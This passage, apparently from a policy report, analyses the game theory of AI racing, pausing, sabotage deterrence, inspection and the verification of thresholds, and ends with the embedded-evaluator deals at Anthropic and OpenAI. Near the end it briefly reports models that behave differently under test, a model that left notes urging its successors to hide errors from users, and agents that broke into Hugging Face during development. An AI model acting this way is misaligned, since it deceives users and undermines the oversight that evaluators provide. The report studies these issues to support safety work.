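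A firm that is ahead may also go further beyond the threshold before it pauses. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the leader starts above the threshold, races briefly and then stops until both its rival and safety have caught up. The leader has reason to delay the pause because its rival will use that time to close the gap. It overshoots even though the risk in that example is just high enough to rule out all-out racing as an equilibrium.

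The temptation to overshoot the threshold depends on how the risk rises. In the example, the risk is zero at the threshold and grows steadily beyond it, so a little more capability adds only a little danger. If the risk instead jumps to its full level at the threshold and stays there, the leader either stops at once or never stops.

Delay also makes restraint harder. Suppose the risk is a constant 0.9 anywhere above the threshold, and two evenly matched firms are already above it. Pausing until safety catches up is better for them than racing only if the wait is shorter than about 0.12 units of time, or a little under four years on the 30-year scale. If the wait is longer, they will keep racing, even though they would have paced if they had started from the threshold.

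Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. If the threshold rises at three quarters of full speed instead of half, the cutoffs fall from 0.5 and 1.0 to 0.25 and 0.5, so racing is no longer an equilibrium at a constant hazard of 0.9. But if the danger grows gradually enough, racing remains an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

An agreement that suits the firms may not keep them at the safety threshold. Fudenberg and Koh show that if profits grow quickly enough relative to the discount rate and the risk, both firms can earn more by taking turns developing beyond the threshold than by pacing. An outsider who took this cooperation as a sign of caution would be wrong.

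### Pledges with a penalty for breaking them

The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model sign no agreement. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) examines what happens when developers can choose to expose themselves to a penalty. In its main example, pairs drawn from a population of 100 developers race for a prize of 10,000 over about 100 rounds. A developer that takes precautions pays 1 each round and moves at speed 1. A developer that skips them pays nothing and moves at speed 1.5, but risks a disaster that wipes out its earnings.

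If the chance of disaster is 60 percent, the average payoffs per round are roughly as follows.

| A developer's payoff | Rival takes precautions | Rival skips them |
|---|---|---|
| It takes precautions | 51 | 1 |
| It skips them | 61 | 31 |

A developer earns more by skipping precautions whether its rival is careful or careless, but two careful developers earn more than two careless ones. Developers tend to copy whoever earns more rather than work out the best choice themselves, so carelessness spreads. This conflict between individual and shared interests exists when the chance of disaster is between 33 and 78 percent. Above that range carefulness spreads by itself, and below it two careless developers earn more than two careful ones.

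Han and colleagues then let each pair of developers pledge to take precautions. The pledge takes effect only if both agree, and a developer that breaks it loses speed. In the main example, its speed falls from 1.5 to 0.5, half that of a rival that takes precautions. A developer that refuses to pledge can skip precautions without penalty.

In the lower part of the conflict range, the strategy that comes to dominate is to pledge, take precautions with others who pledge, punish those who cheat, and skip precautions with anyone who refuses to pledge. Refusing is unattractive because a developer who refuses can't exploit a careful rival. This is another form of the threat to race. At higher risk, most developers take precautions without pledging. Some cheats survive when the penalty hurts the punisher as much as the cheat. Results are similar when an outside institution does the punishing.

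Han and colleagues favour pledges over penalising everyone who skips precautions, because a general penalty also suppresses risk-taking where the risk is low. But that advantage depends on the assumption that a disaster hurts only the developer that caused it. In this model, a 30 percent chance of disaster counts as low, and developers that take that risk are doing what is best for the group. If the disaster could be an epidemic, letting developers opt out would be much harder to defend.

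The model also assumes that partners notice every breach, that the race is short, and that developers learn by copying successful members of a large population. The few companies at the frontier don't have thousands of finished races to learn from. It is also unclear who could slow a developer that cheats by two thirds. A cloud provider or a government might be able to, but a competitor has few lawful ways to do so.

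### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

A state can also punish a rival by attacking its AI project. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, proposed using the threat of such attacks as a deterrent. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The United States and China would each limit dangerous development at home and threaten to disable any project of the other's that could upset the balance of power. The attacks could escalate from covert sabotage and cyberattacks to physical strikes on data centres and, at the extreme, wider hostilities.

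*Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), tests the plan against seven conditions for successful deterrence. MIRI agrees that states will act against a rival that is building superintelligence, but it wants to stop development much earlier than the plan would.

| Condition | MIRI's assessment of the plan |
|---|---|
| A state can't do the unwanted thing without crossing the line | Doubtful, because it can advance in small steps |
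| Rivals can monitor the line | Doubtful, especially from abroad |
| States can communicate the line clearly | Not yet, because the plan doesn't define it precisely |
| The threatening state is able to carry out its threat | It could probably delay a project but not stop it |
| It is willing to | Uncertain for open attacks, which could lead to a wider conflict |
| The punishment outweighs the gain | Doubtful if the prize is lasting dominance |
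| The target responds to costs and benefits | Possibly, though fear or ambition could make leaders reckless |

The plan's most important line is at automated AI research. In a post that MIRI quotes, Hendrycks gave the example of thousands of AI systems doing fully automated research, which he considered the most credible path to superintelligence. He expected this to take months and thought a rival could detect and disrupt it in that time.

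MIRI replies that the process might go too fast for anyone to respond, and that waiting until such systems are running leaves almost no room for error. For example, a rival might need three months to be sure of what it is seeing and another month to decide what to do. If the process takes six months, the rival has two months left to act, and if it takes four, the rival has none. The rival would also need time for a second attempt at sabotage, since the first may fail.

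A rival may not be able to see when an AI is training its own successor. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion article in The New Indian Express, points out that a data centre doing this looks the same from outside as one answering everyday questions. A spy inside the company might know more, but even the company's own staff would find it hard to name the day their research became fully automated, for the same reasons that this threshold is easy to cross in small steps.

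The line could be set earlier, when a model can automate research, instead of when it is used to do so. MIRI sees three problems with this. A model that is better at programming is usually better at AI research too, so the line would also cover much ordinary development. Developers can't reliably predict how good their next model will be at a given task. They can also make a model much more capable after training, so a foreign government would have to monitor finished models as well.

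*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a state need not depend on spies to monitor its rivals, because the threat of an attack gives it leverage to demand inspections. MIRI calls this circular, because the threat requires a line that the state can see being crossed before there are any inspections. A state could avoid this problem by treating a refusal to admit inspectors as crossing the line, since anybody can see a refusal. But it would then have to threaten projects that might be harmless, and a country with a harmless project would have little assurance that restraint would keep it safe.

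### How well would sabotage have to work?

Suppose successful sabotage sends a developer in the running example back to 100 and destroys equipment worth another 20. That leaves it with 80, as the penalty of 50 did, so the threat again deters crossing if sabotage has more than a 60 percent chance of success. But if crossing were worth 1,000 instead of 130, sabotage would have to succeed about 98 percent of the time to deter it.

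This is a problem for the plan, which describes the stakes as something close to world dominance. MIRI doubts that sabotage could be so reliable. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training and can return to an earlier saved version if they notice tampering. The Stuxnet worm probably affected only about 11 percent of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached. AI chips spread across different buildings and operators would be at least as hard to disable all at once.

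A MIRI analyst watched teams play the United States and China in simulated crises, and the teams often sabotaged each other's AI projects. The attacks slowed development but never stopped it. MIRI says the sample is small, and people playing a game may behave differently from governments. Slowing development could still be useful. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, sabotage that permanently halved both sides' speed would have the same effect as pacing, as long as it did not also slow safety research.

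A state that can't be confident of stopping a project can threaten a wider attack, the top step of the plan's escalation ladder. The target may doubt that anyone would start a war over a training run, and if it guesses wrong, the result is a war. Critics saw the same weakness in Eisenhower's threat of general nuclear war. The plan's defence is that states can start with small, covert attacks and show their determination gradually, which gives the other side a chance to back down. MIRI accepts that this could help, and that cautious leaders may decline a gamble with a high chance of failure even when the prize is enormous.

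In April 2025 MIRI asked why states weren't yet visibly using threats or sabotage, beyond export controls, to stop AI progress, and left the question open. Governments may not have believed that AI could upset the balance of power, in which case threats may come as capabilities rise. Or they may have doubted that sabotage would work, in which case more capable AI alone wouldn't change their minds.

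### Drawing the line earlier

MIRI proposes instead drawing the line at the manufacture of advanced chips, or at the concentration of large numbers of them in data centres, and argues that states could monitor this line and act on it in practice. An attack on a chip factory also sets a rival back more than an attack on one training run, because the rival can resume the run from a saved copy but would have to rebuild the factory.

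Arms control offers some evidence that rivals can hold each other to a limit when they can detect violations. The New Indian Express notes that the 1963 test ban covered nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which other countries could detect from a distance. It left out underground tests, which they could not detect that way.

MIRI acknowledges that an earlier line delays the benefits of advanced AI along with the dangers. An earlier line also increases the temptation to cross, as moving the trigger from 100 to 85 did in the running example. A line at chips is worth having only if it is so much easier to monitor that a response becomes likely enough to outweigh these disadvantages. It is probably easier to monitor than a line at automated research, but nobody has shown that the difference is large enough.

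### What developers have agreed

In *Coordinated pausing* (2023), Alaga and Schuett proposed a joint limit under which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities should pause and notify the others, who would pause related work too. The shared pause removes one reason to hide a bad result, since rivals can't use the time to overtake. But it also keeps developers in their current order, which suits the leader better than a developer that hopes to catch up.

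In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which asked Washington to back joint work with other countries on ways to control the speed of AI development. A copy of the signatory list saved on GitHub on 28 July (akrolsmir, 2026) has 1,134 entries, and the total had reached 1,386 by September. The letter shows that many people inside the companies would welcome a limit, and staff are among the few groups that can put real pressure on a developer. But the letter requests tools to enforce a limit without setting one, and 267 of the signatories on the July list, almost a quarter, were unwilling to be named.

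AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, written the next month, argued that it may be good to start regulation in the United States and extend it abroad later. One reason was that slowing American companies would also slow China, because the American models available to Chinese companies would be less capable.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive joined the call. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) argues that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up, but it does not ask for a halt. He said that even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the danger (*Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, The Indian Express).

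His proposal has three steps. First, every frontier company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with China at one of four levels of ambition, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause.

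Each level of coordination with China needs more trust and verification than the one before, so governments could make progress on the easier levels while they argued about the rest. The third level, a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves, is already much harder. Amodei modeled it on the SALT agreements, which limited missiles during the Cold War. The New Indian Express objects that satellites could count missiles, but nobody can measure from outside how fast AI systems improve themselves.

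Companies face a different obstacle to coordination, because competitors that agree to hold back their products may be breaking antitrust law. Amodei wants a government waiver, but the law has a good reason to exist, since an agreement to slow down can also be an agreement to compete less. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should police itself at all, and points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Fudenberg and Koh's model can't settle this argument because it measures success by the firms' profits.

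Sam Altman of OpenAI said he agreed with Amodei about pacing and promised to admit outside evaluators, as Anthropic had. Elon Musk replied, "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither statement endorses the whole plan, and that the companies continue to invest heavily in more capable systems. The promises cover only outside observation, and none of the companies has said what pace would be too fast or what it would do if another went faster.

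These statements may still matter. In the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint depends on whether each firm expects the other to reciprocate, and a public statement can change that expectation. But the companies would need to say much more precisely what they expect of each other.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) discusses principles for legislation and Anthropic's voluntary steps towards them. A law would remove some of the uncertainty about domestic rivals, but it would not bind developers in China.

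### Slowing down while staying ahead of China

Amodei wants the United States to slow down without letting China overtake it, and supports tighter chip controls and stronger protection against the theft and copying of models. A lead makes this possible for a while. If American developers are six months ahead and halve their speed while Chinese developers maintain theirs, the Chinese take a year to catch up. The Americans make six months' progress in that year, which gives safety researchers six more months than they would have had at full speed.

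In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, the leader lets its rival catch up, and then both pace. But Amodei's plan is meant to prevent China from catching up, so the model doesn't show that such an unequal arrangement would last. A follower that expects to stay behind also has less reason to accept a limit.

The New Indian Express describes another model, from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, of a race in which the leader would pause but the laggard would use the pause to overtake. In the model, this problem ends if the laggard comes to see a catastrophe as worse than it had thought, but not if its supply of chips is restricted. If the model is right, sharing evidence of dangerous incidents with Beijing could do more for a joint limit than export controls. The opposing view is that export controls keep the leader far enough ahead to pause alone without being overtaken.

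Neither government welcomed the proposal at first. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Chinese side called the idea a "Cold War playbook". The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, described it as an attempt to hold back China's AI development and exclude China from global governance.

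### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

On 25 September 2026, after a summit in Washington, the White House announced that the United States and China had agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the dialogue would meet by November. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. The two texts are almost the same, except that Washington calls it the Super Intelligence Dialogue, using Trump's preferred term for AI, and Beijing calls it the AI Dialogue.

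On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He also said, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), that the dialogue was meant to prevent misunderstandings. Such a dialogue could help states that threaten each other over AI. If a Chinese system accidentally attacked an American network, for example, a quick call might stop Washington from treating the attack as deliberate. Shared testing methods would also help if the governments ever wanted a common threshold, because they would first have to agree on how to measure capability.

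Six days later the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad, and China objected. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that when Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for closer communication on AI's safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control.

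Back in Washington, Trump announced that he and Xi had agreed to "joint guardrails" on AI, though in September he had been reluctant to add any. He did not say what they would cover or when negotiations would start, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Bessent said that both leaders wanted a human involved in any major military operation, as reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

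The governments have not announced a level of AI capability that either must stay below, or how they would respond if one of them exceeded it. The rule on military operations concerns how armed forces use AI, however capable it is, and another country would find it very hard to check whether a person had really made a decision.

American policy on chips and data centres isn't a joint limit either. The chip rules restrict only China, and at the same press conference Trump promised to keep pushing for new data centres in the United States and to penalise companies that try to build them elsewhere. A mutual limit like the one MIRI proposes would require the United States to accept limits on its own construction.

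Bessent also said that American developers had to keep their lead, and that China was probably many years behind in making chips. If he is right, China's threat to resume the race would do little to deter Washington. In the two-developer example, crossing was unattractive only because the rival could follow to 130. If the rival can't get past 100, the leader expects 130 for crossing and 100 for stopping. A government in the rival's position would then need some other threat, such as sabotage, which it could threaten even while behind.

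## How does verification change the incentive to approach or cross a threshold?

A developer that crosses a threshold loses nothing unless somebody notices. In the running example, it stops at 100 only if it thinks punishment is at least 60 percent likely. That likelihood is the chance that the state detects the crossing, multiplied by the chance that it then responds. If the developer thinks the state is 80 percent likely to respond once it detects a crossing, the chance of detection must be at least 75 percent, because 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. If it thinks a response is only 60 percent likely, detection must be certain, and if it thinks a response is less than 60 percent likely, even perfect inspections won't deter it.

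The chance of punishment is the chance of detection multiplied by the chance of a response, so a state usually gains more by raising the lower of the two. With a 90 percent chance of detection and a 50 percent chance of a response, the chance of punishment is 45 percent. Perfect detection would raise it only to 50 percent, while raising the chance of a response to 70 percent would raise it to 63 percent.

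### Why inspectors and developers keep each other guessing

Inspections are expensive, so a state has to decide how often to make them. Game theorists study this choice with the inspection game. In the version below, each inspection lowers the state's payoff by 3 points and reveals any crossing, and the state punishes every crossing it finds. A missed crossing lowers the state's payoff by 30 points, and a caught one lowers it by 15, because the state can undo part of the damage.

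| | Developer stops at 100 | Developer goes to 130 |
|---|---|---|
| State inspects | Developer 100, state −3 | Developer 80, state −18 |
| State doesn't inspect | Developer 100, state 0 | Developer 130, state −30 |

Neither side can settle on one choice. If the state always inspected, the developer would always stop at 100, and each inspection would waste 3 of the state's points. If the state then stopped inspecting, the developer would cross, and the state would want to inspect again.

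In the only equilibrium, both sides act unpredictably. The state inspects 60 percent of the time, which makes crossing worth exactly 100 to the developer. The developer crosses 20 percent of the time, so an inspection has a one-in-five chance of saving 15 points. That is worth 3 points on average, which equals the 3 points the state gives up to inspect. Real companies and regulators don't choose at random, but the percentages can also describe a group of developers in which one in five crosses and the state can't tell which.

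If the penalty doubles to 100, the state needs to inspect only 30 percent of the time to make the developer indifferent between crossing and complying. The developer still crosses 20 percent of the time, because that rate depends on the state's payoffs and not on the penalty. The state's average loss stays at 6 points. To reduce crossing, the state has to lose fewer points per inspection or make inspections more useful. If the state lost 1.5 points per inspection, the developer would cross only 10 percent of the time.

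This result assumes that the state decides each time whether an inspection is worthwhile. If it could commit in advance to inspecting slightly more than 60 percent of the time, the developer would always stop, and the state's average loss would fall from 6 points to about 1.8. A larger penalty would then help too, because the state could commit to half as many inspections. Inspection therefore has its own credibility problem, since an inspector who expects to find nothing is tempted to skip the inspection. A law that requires regular tests removes that temptation, and so does a permanent office inside the company.

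### When the test is wrong

Real tests make two kinds of error. They miss some crossings, and they accuse some developers that have complied. Let d be the chance that a test flags a developer that has crossed, f the chance that it flags one that hasn't, and b the chance that the state responds to a flag. Crossing must still raise the developer's risk of punishment by more than 60 percentage points, so it stops only if

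b(d − f) > 0.6

When b is 80 percent, the test must flag developers that cross at a rate more than 75 percentage points higher than developers that comply. A test that catches 90 percent of crossings and wrongly accuses 5 percent of compliant developers is good enough. One that catches 90 percent but wrongly accuses 20 percent is not, because complying lowers a developer's risk of being flagged by only 70 points.

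A regulator that worries only about missed crossings can end up encouraging them. Suppose it lowers the score at which the test flags a developer, so that the test flags 97 percent of crossings instead of 90, but also 30 percent of compliant developers instead of 10. Crossing then raises a developer's chance of being flagged by 67 percentage points instead of 80, so some developers that would have stopped now cross.

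A second test can help if its errors are unrelated to those of the first. If the state acts only when both tests are positive, the test that catches 90 percent and wrongly flags 20 percent becomes a procedure that catches 81 percent and wrongly flags 4 percent. The difference rises from 70 points to 77, which is just enough. However, two tests built from similar questions are likely to be wrong about the same model.

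### Better tests bring developers closer to the line

A developer that fears a false accusation will stay some distance below the threshold. Suppose the state tests a model after the developer has stopped improving it, and punishes any score above 100. The score can be wrong by up to 10 points in either direction, with all errors in that range equally likely. A developer at 90 is safe because its score cannot exceed 100. Each further point of capability is worth 1 to the developer but raises the chance of a false accusation by 5 percentage points, an expected loss of 2.5, so the developer stays at 90.

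| Largest test error | Where the developer stops | Advantage over crossing to 130 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 80 | 0 |
| 10 points | 90 | 10 |
| 2 points | 98 | 18 |

A more accurate test brings compliant developers closer to the threshold and makes crossing it less attractive. Effective verification can therefore increase the number of developers just below the line, so a cluster there is poor evidence that inspections have failed.

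Whether a more accurate test makes the developer safer depends on where the danger begins. If it begins at 95, the developer stops short of it at 90 under the crude test but advances past it to 98 under the accurate one. A state that improves its test may therefore need to lower its trigger. With the trigger at 97 and an error of 2 points, the developer would stop at 95, and crossing would still leave it 15 points worse off.

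### How long can a rival's progress stay hidden?

Rivals that restrain each other by threatening to resume the race must be able to tell when one of them speeds up. But a company may use a new AI model internally for months before releasing it. Fudenberg and Koh include this delay in their model of two firms and a rising safety threshold. Each firm sees its rival's capability only after a lag, L, when the rival deploys its AI model. Each firm paces until it discovers that the other has raced, and then it races too.

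A firm that races secretly can build a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival reacts, where g is the speed at which safety advances. It then keeps that lead. The value of cheating is

B(L) = ∫₀ᴸ exp(−(r − α + βg)s − Λ(s)) ds + exp(β(1 − g)L) ∫_L^∞ exp(−(r − α + β)s − Λ(s)) ds

The discount rate is r. The cheat's profits rise with its own capability at rate α and fall with its rival's at rate β. Λ(s) is the hazard accumulated by time s, counted from when the cheat's secret progress reaches the market. The first integral covers the period when the rival's products still reflect its slower pace, and the second covers the period after the rival has responded. Permanent pacing is worth 1/(r − g(α − β)), so firms can sustain it only if B(L) is no larger than this value.

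With the values used earlier (α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = ½) and a constant hazard h above the safety threshold, the formula becomes

B(L) = 1/(1.5 + h) − [1/(1.5 + h) − 1/(2 + h)] exp(−(1.5 + h)L)

Pacing is worth 0.40. At a hazard of 0.9, cheating is worth 0.345 if the rival notices at once, and its value approaches 0.417 as the time the rival takes to notice grows. Cheating and pacing are worth the same when the rival takes about 0.61 units of time to notice. The table gives other cases, and its last column uses the earlier scale, on which one unit of time is 30 years. These values are calculated from Fudenberg and Koh's formula and are not results they report.

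| Constant hazard | Longest lag at which pacing survives | In years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | None | None |
| 0.6 | 0.09 | 2.6 |
| 0.75 | 0.27 | 8 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 | 18 |
| Above 1.0 | Any lag | Any lag |

Firms can tolerate a longer delay when the technology is more dangerous, because a firm that cheats is also exposed to the danger it creates. At a hazard of 0.9, a delay of 0.61 gives the cheating firm a lead that raises its profits by about 36 percent, which only just compensates for the risk. At a hazard of 0.6, a lead that raises profits by about 4.5 percent is enough.

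The number of years depends on the example's time scale. If everything happened 30 times faster, the longest tolerable lags at hazards of 0.9 and 0.6 would be about seven months and one month. The model also assumes that hidden models bring neither profit nor danger until their release. If a company uses a hidden model to speed up its research, it can build a larger lead in the same time, though it also brings some of the danger forward. A short lag makes pacing possible but doesn't guarantee it, because joint racing remains an equilibrium at every lag.

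Faster detection doesn't always help. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study a related race between two firms, in which stopping is permanent and each firm learns that the other has stopped only after a random delay. If detection is very slow, both firms may race until disaster, because neither expects its own stop to lead the other to stop in time. If detection is fast, both eventually stop, but each would prefer to stop second.

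This temptation matters most when a firm moderately trusts its rival but suspects the rival may be a reckless type that never stops. With faster news, a firm loses less by waiting for confirmation before it stops. Better monitoring can therefore eliminate an equilibrium in which both firms stop immediately, and still better monitoring can restore it. If trust is low enough, both firms race to disaster in every equilibrium. Monitoring of rivals' conduct may therefore work only if firms already have some trust in each other.

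### When proof of compliance gives away too much

Better monitoring may deter cheating, but it can also expose military secrets. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is the main reason agreements to limit arms are rare. A government can prove that it isn't building a forbidden weapon by letting inspectors go wherever they like. But a visit to a military base may also reveal its weak points or the quality of other weapons, and the inspecting side could use that knowledge in a war.

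In their model, one state might arm in secret and another might monitor it. Leaving aside discounting, the first state complies only if

(λ + τ(1 − λ))S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds in one period, and τ is the chance that the monitor notices an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the total benefit of the agreement, G is what the state would gain by arming successfully instead of being punished, and k is what the attempt costs. The left-hand side is the reward a cheating state can expect to lose, and the right-hand side is what it can expect to gain.

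Suppose λ is 20 percent, S is 20, G is 60 and k is 2. The monitor must then notice at least 37.5 percent of attempts. If the weapon is more powerful and G is 90, it must notice at least 75 percent. Suppose also that monitoring good enough to notice more than half of attempts would reveal so much that the monitoring state would do better to attack. An agreement on the weaker weapon is then possible, with detection anywhere between 37.5 and 50 percent. No agreement on the stronger weapon is possible, because the detection it requires is above the 50 percent limit.

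If inspectors could learn only whether the other side was complying, the model implies that some agreement would always be possible, however great the temptation to cheat. The model includes missed violations but not false accusations, which would make agreement harder.

Coe and Vaynman test the argument on three periods. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The sites it guarded most closely included Saddam Hussein's palaces and the office that concealed weapons work and protected him. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams, and the United States was trying to have him overthrown. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. Iraq did intend to restart the programmes once sanctions ended, so fear for the regime may not have been its only motive for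 obstructing inspectors.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not aircraft or armies. Battleships took years to build, and spies and newspapers could follow their construction. Nobody could tell military aircraft production from civilian production without inspections, and Britain opposed those partly because they would have revealed how low its stocks of war material were.

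The Cold War offers the most useful comparison because the same two rivals first failed to agree on limits to nuclear weapons and then succeeded. Talks on freezing nuclear arsenals failed in 1964, but SALT I succeeded after satellites made it possible to count missiles from space. Intermediate-range missiles on mobile launchers were harder to see. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections at any time and place, then realised that it couldn't accept Soviet inspectors on those terms. The 1987 treaty instead relied on narrower inspections. At one factory, a sensor would show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

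These cases support the argument well, but they don't show how often the trade-off is decisive. Coe and Vaynman note that the arms races in the three periods account for about 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries, but that figure measures the size of the races, not how much the trade-off contributed to them. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that both sides must be open to a deal before the problem of verifying it arises.

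Verification looks hard for AI. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, describe the dilemma of states that want to curb military competition in a dual-use technology without limiting its valuable civilian uses. A thorough check of an AI model could also require access to its weights, training data and code, which a rival would want to steal.

Coe and Vaynman suggest one solution to this problem: a third party that sees everything but reports only whether a state is complying. Both sides would have to trust it to be competent, impartial and discreet.

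### What outsiders can check in an AI project

Large data centres are the easiest part of an AI project to observe. They use a great deal of electricity and need visible cooling equipment, so a foreign government can find many of them by satellite. But it can't tell from the outside what the chips are computing.

Inspectors inside a data centre could learn more if each chip kept a tamper-proof record of its work, and they would only need to read a sample of the records. If a developer uses 1 percent of its chips for a forbidden training run, inspectors who check 138 chips at random have a 75 percent chance of finding at least one that took part, however large the data centre is. If the run uses only 0.1 percent of the chips, they need to check nearly 1,400 for the same chance. The calculation assumes that nobody can forge the records and that inspectors know where all the chips are, because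 they can't sample chips in a secret building.

Tests of a model's capability are less reliable because they tend to miss threshold crossings, even before users add anything to the finished model. A model that completes a dangerous task under realistic conditions clearly has the ability, but one that fails may only have had poor tools or too little time.

Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that earlier research by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, found evidence of this. It also reports that during training, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes that advised its successors to hide errors from users. A more capable model may be better at recognising tests, so the error in test results could grow just as a developer nears its threshold.

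The other weakness is timing, since outsiders have often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face much earlier in development, when such a test could not have caught it. While only employees have access to a misaligned model (one that pursues aims its developers did not intend), it might also interfere with the training of its successor. And some of the risk lies in the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every internal use of a model, which an outsider can't assess by testing the model.

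### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Amodei and Altman promised outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. Amodei's proposal included offices, access badges and company laptops, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*.

Anthropic's reasoning resembles Coe and Vaynman's case for a third party. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it couldn't make all its safety information public because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Instead, it would show the information to evaluators, who would publish their conclusions and as much of the evidence as they could.

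By late November the two companies had announced seven arrangements with six organisations.

| Company | Evaluator | Subject | Access and terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Employee-like access for six people |
| Anthropic | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit | The chemical and biological weapons part of a company risk report | Narrow access, and needs approval to publish |
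| Anthropic | Accenture, through its AI business Faculty | Model tests and attempts to defeat safeguards | Early stage, with Anthropic paying |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' controls | Six people for four months |
| OpenAI | METR | Misaligned behaviour in one large training run, and OpenAI's monitoring | Records and saved versions from that run |
| OpenAI | Transluce, an AI research nonprofit | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks on site |
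| OpenAI | Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models | Problems that appear during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

METR's arrangement with Anthropic comes closest to the original promise. Six METR staff have roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, but they can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing the redacted material. Shortly before the announcement, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish.

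OpenAI announced its arrangements a month later in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI offered assessors some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data and saved versions of models. Apollo Research's access covers agreed questions, models and periods. UA.News reports that OpenAI may withhold information for security, feasibility or intellectual property reasons, but has agreed not to do so merely because it is unfavourable.

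Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo's team can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved, and that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits essential to the agreement. This right somewhat deters concealment, because a company that hides a great deal will have to accept a report that says so.

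Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of what Altman promised. He notes that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention Altman's earlier, stronger pledge. His criticism of the terms seems fair, since employees don't usually need permission to talk to most of their colleagues.

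Both companies also choose their own evaluators, which raises the same doubts about independence as the accord's auditors do. Accenture runs a joint business group with Anthropic, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody should assess a company they do other significant business with.

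The programmes are also not designed mainly to determine whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. The assessors at OpenAI will study how models behave and whether the company would notice misbehaviour. SecureBio's work is more relevant, because thresholds commonly cover chemical and biological weapons, but it is reviewing what Anthropic wrote about the risk.

Fudenberg and Koh name METR as an evaluator that could shorten the lag between a company's internal progress and its discovery by rivals. To do so, METR would have to tell outsiders promptly how capable the company's unreleased models are. Reports that appear after months of work would shorten the lag less. Anthropic also considers information on computing power and training commercially sensitive. Evaluators could instead report only whether any internal model had passed a set capability level, much as the sensor at the missile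 factory identified banned missiles, but the companies would first have to agree on that level.

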